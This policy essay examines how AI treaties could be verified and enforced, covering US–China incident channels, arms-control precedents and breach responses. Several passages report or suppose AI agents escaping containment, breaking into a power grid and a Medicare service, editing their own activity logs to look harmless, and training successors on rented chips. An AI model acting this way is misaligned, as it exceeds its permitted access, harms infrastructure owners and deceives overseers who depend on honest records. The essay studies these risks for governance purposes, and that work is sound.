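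A new organisation could have its own voting rules, pay scale and technical staff, but it would take time to build. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when states signed an AI treaty would take less than 10²³ after four years. An inspection plan written at signing would then be designed for training runs more than a thousand times larger than that capability required.

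States could avoid this delay by following the example of the test-ban organisation, whose preparatory commission has built nearly all of the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. States that sign an AI treaty could pay a similar commission to hire staff, test instruments and visit volunteer sites from the first day. The IAEA and the OPCW could lend it experienced inspectors to train the recruits.

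A new inspectorate is therefore the better choice for the data centres, but existing bodies could take on other tasks. The scientific panel could advise on thresholds, and the network of institutes could develop tests, preferably with Chinese experts. The OPCW could help write the tests for chemical weapons knowledge, probably without amending its convention, since the convention already forbids members to help anyone make such weapons. The OECD could use its experience with voluntary reports to help design the registry, but if it ran the registry, China and Russia would not be members.

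## Setting up direct US–China arrangements

The US government rejects the idea of a new global inspectorate, which would take years to negotiate, but it is more willing to talk directly to Beijing. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular AI dialogue in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, endorsed diplomacy on AI but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

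### Why two countries might go first

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind, as Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An agreement between them would therefore cover most of the training runs that a global treaty would be meant to control. It would also avoid their long-standing disagreement about the UN's role in overseeing AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The two countries could inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did, without first setting up an organisation.

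An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, considers when both governments would want such a deal. In its test case, each country must declare training runs above a set size in advance and accept monitoring of them. Both might agree if they expect AI development to continue anyway, if neither thinks a small lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. But a government that expects whoever gets ahead to stay ahead has a strong reason to hide its largest runs, even if inspections make hiding them harder.

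Other countries would dislike rules written by the United States and China, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An agreement that binds only those two countries would be easier to defend, though it would eventually have to include others.

### The machinery that Washington and Moscow used

The United States and the Soviet Union managed their arms-control treaties through regular meetings of officials rather than leaving this to summits. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences created the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and technical advisers. The commission kept its discussions secret unless both sides agreed to publish them, so a government could correct a fault without publicly admitting it.

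This worked well for ambiguous cases. In the 1970s, American crews put shelters over missile silos during construction work, and the Soviets complained that the shelters hid the silos from their satellites. The United States eventually cut the shelters' size by about half. American officials also asked why a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking long-range missiles during tests, and the activity soon stopped.

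The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow early-warning radars. Soviet officials insisted for years that it tracked objects in space, and the commission had no way to make them answer honestly. They admitted the violation only in 1989.

The nuclear risk reduction centres had a simpler job. Under a 1987 agreement, the State Department opened one in Washington and the Soviet defence ministry opened one in Moscow. From 1988, officers at both centres exchanged standard messages, such as notices of missile launches, but did not negotiate. The agreed formats made the messages easy to understand, and someone was on duty day and night to read them.

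New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, relied on these centres. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in its first 12 years, or nearly six a day. The treaty also created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which could change technical procedures without new ratification as long as the changes did not affect either side's basic rights or duties.

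An AI message link should have its own agreement, so that it can keep working if a treaty fails. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission in November 2022, suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and had not returned when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. But when it suspended participation, Russia said it would keep announcing missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988.

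#### An AI version

A contact point would be cheap. It would need about 11 staff in each capital to keep two people on duty day and night, using the same staffing assumptions as for the alarm desk earlier.

The joint commission would have to meet more often than its Cold War predecessors, because six months of gains in training efficiency could more than halve the compute needed for a given capability. Monthly meetings would be more suitable, and either side should be able to convene a special session within a day or two.

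Each country would also need a list of technical experts whom the other had accepted in advance, with visas and security arrangements already in place. Some of these experts already know one another. According to a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University, the university and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 expert dialogues on AI and security since October 2019. Each institution has also published three reports on AI terms, which would help the commission avoid disputes caused by translation.

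### What exists so far

The two governments last held official AI talks in May 2024, under President Biden, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. At their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who directs China's economic policy, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

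The leaders approved the plan in Washington days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

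| Arrangement | Who runs it | What each side must report | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | US Treasury; Vice-Premier He Lifeng led China's side in September | Nothing | Members, timetable, power to settle anything |
| AI incident channel | No office named by mid-November | Serious incidents involving its own models, by Bessent's account | Threshold, deadline, contents of a message, duty to reply |
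| Understanding on military AI | No office named | Nothing | Exact wording, meaning of "major" actions, any checks |
| Memorandum on military crises | The two armed forces | Unknown | Signing date, whether it covers AI |

The incident channel is in theory the most useful of the four, but it is also the least finished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident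 for an attack.

#### The November round

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is correct, the round took place on 19 November.

Before that meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His account afterwards, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covered military AI, chips and trade, but not an exchange on testing or a session between technical officials.

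#### Human control of military AI

Bessent did announce an understanding on military AI. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major military actions", which is a narrower commitment. An AI system that picks a single target for a drone is making a military decision, but few commanders would call the strike a major action.

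The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved in each decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but what would violate it is much less clear than under the 2024 agreement.

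### Turning goals into claims that both sides can check

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They argue that verifying AI commitments could widen the range of risks on which the two governments cooperate, because each would have more reason to believe the other was keeping its word. Negotiators have to turn a goal into concrete claims before anyone can verify it.

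A goal such as "keep dangerous AI agents under control" is too vague to check. Negotiators could narrow it to a rule that developers must test the most capable agents on isolated machines. A developer could then claim that a particular machine had no route to the internet between two dates, and an inspector could check this by examining the network equipment and its records. Under a limit on training, the developer might instead claim that a set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones.

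Some goals are hard to turn into claims that the other side can check. For example, "Keep humans in charge of military AI" might become the claim that an officer approved every strike, but the evidence would be command records that no army would show to a rival.

Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. Other researchers' work helps show why one approach alone would not be enough.

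Oversight relies on people, such as regulators, auditors and inspectors. Much of it could start now, but each government would have to trust the other's overseers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, leaves open how China and the United States would each confirm that the other was enforcing its own rules. Joint teams or visits from the other side could help.

Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* describes records that reveal any tampering and show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can also give an outsider mathematical proof that an event took place without revealing anything about the model's weights. But these methods cover only the computing that an operator submits for checking. The operator of a secret data centre would submit nothing, so inspectors and satellites would still have to look for the site.

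*How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis for its estimate that outsiders can detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. At the speed used earlier, such a site could perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. The analysis does not show the smallest site that outsiders could detect.

Infrastructure means equipment built into or around the data centre. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which each country's data centres contain specialised verification hardware, and a separate data centre, checked by both countries, analyses the evidence without exposing secrets. A practical obstacle to such schemes is that the two countries may never agree on a chip they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this with a method that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a cluster.

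#### Research that both sides can trust

Some of these methods are more mature than others. Shih and colleagues call for more research and testing, and for work with public authorities and the engineers who run AI systems. They also consider how both countries could come to trust the research, since a device designed by one side alone would raise the suspicions described earlier.

Verification is a fairly safe subject for joint work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) weighed the risk that cooperation would leak secrets or advance harmful capabilities, and concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, who both co-wrote it, also worked on the November paper.

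IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. The two countries could start modestly, with a test cluster where engineers from each side try to fool the other's instruments. The cluster would run an openly available model, so neither side would have to expose a valuable one.

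### When an AI agent breaks into a power grid

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets onto the internet and breaks into the control system of a power company in eastern China. It is 3 a.m. on a winter Sunday in Washington and 4 p.m. in Beijing.

Engineers at the power company see switches opening that nobody has touched. They disconnect the system and call the national authorities, who trace the traffic to rented servers in Oregon. At this point, officials in Beijing cannot easily tell whether the cause is an escaped test agent or an American cyberattack.

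The developer should now call the US government, as the Super Intelligence Force has told American developers to do after security incidents. But the developer has to notice the problem first. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare data service during an internal exercise. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If China were told that late about a similar incident in its power grid, it would find any explanation very hard to believe.

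If the developer does report promptly, an official in Washington has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell China about, and the two governments have published no threshold. The Treasury leads the dialogue, but it may not be the office that receives the report, and the official may not know whether to call He Lifeng's staff, the Chinese foreign ministry or the internet regulator. A duty desk in each capital would quickly settle which offices should talk to each other.

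China could also call first and ask whether the agent is American. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report incidents involving its own models. Neither side has said whether a victim may use it to ask questions, or how soon the other side must answer.

#### What Washington could tell Beijing

In the first hour, Washington could safely tell China the developer's name, when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it used, and whether staff had shut it down. Washington could also send a list of the commands the agent sent to the grid, which would help Chinese engineers find anything it left behind.

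Sharing details of the security flaw that let the agent in is harder. Chinese engineers need them to protect other power companies, but American utilities may use the same equipment, and the details could help Chinese hackers attack those utilities. Washington might want to wait until American companies had repaired their systems, which would leave the Chinese grid exposed in the meantime. The two governments should agree on a disclosure rule before an incident, perhaps with a fixed maximum delay.

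Washington would withhold the model's weights and any intelligence about Chinese networks. Beijing can repair its grid without either. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in the EconoTimes article that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges of this kind, although he warns that distrust may hinder them.

Beijing would also want to know that the American records were genuine. The developer could immediately send Beijing a digital fingerprint of the agent's full activity log and release the entries later, so that Beijing could detect any edits made in between. The fingerprint would not show that the log was accurate to begin with. In the British tests in July, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the log has to come from a system that the agent cannot reach.

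#### Where the channel stops

Once Washington has sent its alert, no published rule governs what happens next. American officials do not have to answer further questions, let Chinese experts speak to the developer, or report what the developer has changed. If Chinese commanders suspected an attack, they could try the military crisis link, but the September announcement contained only a promise to sign a memorandum on it. The Shenzhen understanding would not apply, because no armed force launched the agent.

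With a joint commission, accepted experts from both countries could examine the log within days, and the commissioners could privately discuss whether the developer had contained its agent properly. This would matter most if Beijing doubted that the break-in was an accident. The alert alone would prove very little, because a government that had ordered an attack could also send an apologetic message about an escaped agent.

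### Whether the two governments would use it

Sceptics have good historical reasons to doubt that Chinese officials would answer a hotline call in a crisis. According to Lim and Kok, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Leaders may stay silent because they are angry or have not yet agreed on what to say, and a better phone line would not solve either problem.

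Regular use might make the two countries more likely to answer each other's messages. The nuclear centres handled several messages a day, so answering was a habit and did not require a political decision. An AI channel could carry notices of minor incidents and a daily test message. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues, in the article by Lim and Kok, that a notification system does not require trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. Rivals sometimes act on that recognition. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

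Limits on AI development face stronger objections. When asked whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as an example of the old diplomatic problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep a bargain that benefits both sides. The two countries also continue to compete while they negotiate. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models to copy them, which China denied. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls again.

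*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. The first claim seems right, and it is a serious problem for any deal that freezes current positions. The threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also support Beijing's suspicion that AI safety talks are meant to keep China behind.

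Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable limits rather than trust. This argument is convincing for incident alerts and for rules on isolated testing, which inspectors could check with existing tools. It is less convincing for limits on training, because each government would need evidence that the other had stopped, and the best tools for producing that evidence are still in development. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now. He proposes that the two countries work in parallel, each making progress on AI safety at home.

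Neither government would learn from parallel work what the other was doing, but the institutions could still start small. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments have the political will. A duty desk and a small commission would fit that advice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the two offices there and define a reportable incident without giving up any AI capability.

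## Judging a breach and responding to it

After an alert through the US–China incident channel, someone would still have to establish what happened, decide whether it broke a commitment, and choose a response. Arms-control organisations usually give these three tasks to different people.

### Who decides what

In the earlier example of a site that cannot account for 400,000 chip-days, engineers can measure the gap and estimate how much of it is due to breakdowns. Whether the rest is a breach depends on the treaty's wording and on how much proof the members require. Governments will choose the response themselves rather than leave it to engineers, because the choice involves weighing lost trade, retaliation and possibly war.

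IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-member board. If the board finds that a state has not complied, it must tell all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this process automatic in theory. The Security Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force.

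Separating inspection from punishment protects the inspectors. If the same officials measured the uranium and chose the punishment, the accused state could say they had adjusted the measurement to justify the punishment. A verdict from a board of governments is also harder to dismiss than one from a few technicians, and only governments can back it up with trade measures or armed force.

But each handover gives governments a chance to wait. Inspectors had documented many of Iran's breaches by November 2003, but the board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran in the meantime, and Iran suspended enrichment for much of that period. The delay did achieve something, but governments enforcing an AI treaty would have much less time to spare.

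### Four cases

| Case | First sign | Formal judgement | Response | Time from first sign to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 28 June 1991: inspectors photograph hidden enrichment equipment | 18 July 1991: IAEA board | 15 August 1991: Security Council condemns Iraq and demands unrestricted access | 48 days |
| North Korea | Mid-1992: samples contradict its declaration | 1 April 1993: IAEA board | 14 October 2006: nuclear sanctions | About 14 years |
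| Iran | August 2002: exiles reveal secret sites | September 2005: IAEA board | December 2006: sanctions | 4 years 4 months |
| Syria | March 2017: chemical attacks on Ltamenah | April 2020: OPCW team names the air force | April 2021: Syria loses its vote | 4 years 1 month |

#### Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a large secret programme elsewhere. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 let the IAEA and the new UN commission go almost anywhere. In June, inspectors caught and photographed a convoy moving enrichment machines away from them. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors kept the photographs.

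The Security Council could respond quickly because it had already imposed sanctions on Iraq, which would stay in place until the Council voted to lift them. A veto could therefore prolong the sanctions but not end them. Over the following years the commission supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

The same rule later caused trouble because American officials suggested that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. Reports that American intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq's leaders damaged the commission's reputation. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist.

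#### North Korea

The technical work succeeded in North Korea's case. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspections began in May 1992 and soon suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium. When North Korea refused a special inspection, the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, less than a year after inspections began.

The Council merely called on North Korea to comply. China, which has a veto, opposed sanctions. In June 1994 the board suspended most technical aid, one of the few penalties it controlled. North Korea left the agency three days later.

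Direct talks achieved more. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of power reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. It lasted eight years, until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The IAEA board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council expressed "concern" in April. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear program only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

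#### Iran

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but if any party to the deal complained of a serious violation, they would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single veto of that vote would therefore restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and six earlier resolutions came back into force, as Kitsell (2025), the British ambassador, told the IAEA board. Russia and China call the move invalid, and the procedure could not make them enforce the sanctions.

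A separate dispute concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failures "since 2019", as quoted by Saudi Gazette. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

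The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days after its finding. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, call it the first such referral in 20 years. The board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, so new Council sanctions are unlikely.

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, and nobody outside Iran can now account for it.

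Iran argues that attacks and continuing threats have prevented safe access, according to IntelliNews. This argument is somewhat persuasive after a second war in February 2026, but it doesn't explain why Iran has not told the agency what happened to the uranium. The strikes wrecked the enrichment plants and ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium.

Even if the US and Iran reached a deal, IAEA inspectors would not return automatically. Director general Rafael Grossi said in June that he would have to ask the agency's board for permission to verify any such deal (Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026)). An AI treaty could give its inspectorate this permission in advance.

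#### Syria

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 to avert American air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Chemical attacks continued, and in 2015 the Security Council created a team to name those responsible. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017, weeks after the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack.

No state has a veto at the OPCW's conference of members. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Its Investigation and Identification Team published its first findings in April 2020, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had received this penalty before.

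Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty "largely symbolic", and there is little sign that it changed the government's behaviour. But the OPCW kept investigating and was ready when Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 it announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

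An AI inspectorate should have the right to publish its evidence and name the responsible party even when governments cannot agree on a punishment.

### A month-long run and a slow referral

In North Korea's case, three months passed between the request for a special inspection and the Security Council's mild reply. Even that delay would be too long for an AI agreement, because a prohibited training run can finish in about a month.

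The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires an accused state to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. But the treaty's article on disputes sets no deadline for the council's ruling, so two hesitant governments could still delay it until the training run is over.

The timeline below is faster. It assumes that a declared site with 96,000 H100s, monitored by power meters, is secretly running training that would reach 10²⁶ operations in 30 days.

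| Day | Step | Who acts | Operations if nobody stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts | Operator | 0 |
| 4 | Alarms on two consecutive days; staff demand an explanation and the saved records | Technical staff | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | Without a good explanation, the suspected chips go idle | Operator, under a rule agreed in advance | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | Inspectors enter | Inspectorate | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
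| 8 | Inspectors report what they found | Technical staff | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | An emergency session decides whether it was a breach | Governing board | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 11 | Agreed penalties begin; governments consider others | States | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 | The run would finish | Operator | 10²⁶ |

If the operator obeys the pause, the run stops at a sixth of its planned size, but it passed the 10²⁵ licensing threshold on day 3. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so a dishonest operator could resume the run elsewhere. Inspectors would have to both idle the chips and secure the saved copies.

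An undeclared site would have no meters. The first sign of a breach might be a satellite image or a whistleblower's message after the model was finished, and governments would then have to deal with weights that could already be in several countries.

### What to agree in advance

Treaty members can decide in advance what consequences certain evidence should have, so that technical staff only have to establish whether the evidence exists. This shortens the process without letting inspectors set penalties themselves.

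Many findings will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to them: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive access, a precautionary pause, and partial penalties. Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from combining many small, doubtful violations into a large one. They would also sometimes punish an innocent state, so members should probably use only penalties they can reverse.

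**Automatic suspension** is the fastest step and the most exposed to false alarms. For 200 sites, the daily power test by Kimpson and colleagues would give about 73 false alarms a year. An average site in the earlier inspection plan has 25,000 chips. Idling them costs $1.2 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. If every false alarm paused a site for three days, the lost computing would cost about $260 million a year, more than twice the inspectorate's estimated staff costs.

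Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would cut this to one false suspension in about 14 years, if the daily results were independent. With an 87% chance of detection each day, the rule would still catch 95% of prohibited runs within four days. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster, because an unusual but legal job that triggers an alarm one day may still be running the next. A rival could also hack a site's meters to get the site shut down. The treaty would need a compensation fund and a second kind of evidence, such as network records.

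**An emergency session** guarantees that the board meets in time, but its members may have to vote on limited evidence before experts at home have read it. A hostile state could also demand repeated sessions to disrupt a competitor. The board should decide by a large majority and, as with challenge inspections, the accused should have no vote.

**A cut-off of chip supply** would not affect a run on chips already installed. It would make the next violation harder, but it would also hurt innocent companies and encourage the accused state to build its own chip factories. A supplier country might favour a cut-off because it would weaken a competitor. The snapback rule would help, because the cut-off would start on the board's finding and no single state could block it. Iraq's experience suggests adding an expiry date, perhaps after six months, so that one state cannot prolong the penalty forever.

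**Remote shut-off** would work on chips that are already installed. Scher and colleagues would let their council disable chips whose use it cannot verify, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests chips that deactivate themselves when they exceed a compute limit. Whoever stole the shut-off codes could disable a country's hospitals and banks along with its AI companies, so several governments should have to approve each use of the codes.

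A state could also use a formal finding as an excuse for war. Israel attacked Iran one day after the IAEA board's finding in June 2025. Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding is unlikely to have caused it, but the timing made it easier for Iran to portray the agency as an accomplice. An AI treaty should state that a finding of breach does not authorise force.

### Responses from publicity to sabotage

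Publicising a breach is the easiest response. As with civil aviation audits, a bad result can drive away customers and lead other states to impose restrictions. The threat of publicity works better on a company that sells to the public than on a secret military programme.

Loss of market access, which Trager and colleagues and Aguirre favour, would hurt more, but it would work least well against the United States and China because their home markets are large. If it failed, states could impose wider sanctions. Scher and colleagues list trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps to try before using force, except in emergencies. Sanctions can penalise cheating over several years and may bring a government to negotiate, as they did with Iran before 2015. But they would rarely stop a training run that ends in three weeks, and a permanent member of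 the Security Council can veto UN sanctions against itself.

States could also respond to a breach by no longer complying themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a treaty with no built-in enforcement, in which this threat keeps every party compliant. The threat requires no court or vote, and each party has a strong reason to avoid a world without limits. But if one party cheats secretly and another retaliates openly, the treaty ends, and countries that complied become less safe too. A more limited version would let the injured state suspend one matching duty, such as a cap on new chips, while inspections continued.

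#### The case for sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) argues that a great power would disable a rival's project to build a vastly more powerful AI before the project could succeed. If every state expects this, none can hope to win by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres and chip factories. The standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Falling compute requirements threaten this visibility because smaller sites are harder to find.

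*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of war, but finds several problems with MAIM. The threat can restrain leaders only if they believe it, and some may not know about it. Better chips and algorithms would probably make the standoff temporary. Policing rivals while building systems that strongly favour one's own side might also help a small group seize power.

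The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set rules for attacks. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not seize territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but the aftermath is a reason for caution. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and the attacked state would probably expel the inspectors who might have found them. Sabotage makes most sense when a training run is close to producing something extremely dangerous and every quicker legal step has failed, but that is also when intelligence is hardest to check.

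### When a company or an AI agent breaks the rule

A government may not know about a breach on its territory. Under general international law, a state is responsible for the actions of its agencies and of private parties acting on its instructions. It is not automatically responsible for everything its companies do, but it can break a treaty by failing to prevent actions it promised to prevent.

Scher and colleagues would require each state to stop prohibited research by anyone in its jurisdiction. In their example, a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third. All three governments would have duties, so none could simply refer investigators to the other two instead of acting itself.

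The company would answer under national law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) sets out who might be liable for various harms, including businesses that deploy modified models, platforms that host unverified ones, and computing providers that fail to check their customers. Gomes notes that liability does little about people who misuse AI without a commercial motive.

A treaty could distinguish a company's offence from a state's breach by what the government does after it learns of a prohibited run. If the government stops the run, preserves the records and tells the inspectorate within 48 hours, it would face no penalty. If it stays silent, it would be held responsible for the run as if it were its own. This would give governments a reason to report companies' offences early.

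A dishonest government could abuse the rule by encouraging a company to train a forbidden model, then pretending to discover the violation on day 29. To prevent this, the government should lose its protection unless inspectors supervise the deletion of the weights, so that nobody profits from the training run. Inspectors could confirm that the company had wiped particular machines, but they couldn't rule out that an engineer had kept a copy.

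An AI agent cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so the simplest rule would hold whoever launched it responsible first. Under that rule, Britain would have been responsible for failing to contain the agents in AISI's July 2026 incident, while Anthropic might have had to explain why its model attacked real people.

The launch rule would be too slow if an agent escaped and rented chips abroad to train a successor. The country hosting the chips would have to cut them off immediately, even if it had never heard of the developer. The developer's government would have to supply the agent's activity records and help search for other copies. Neither government should have to accept blame before acting, because a dispute over responsibility could easily last longer than the training run.
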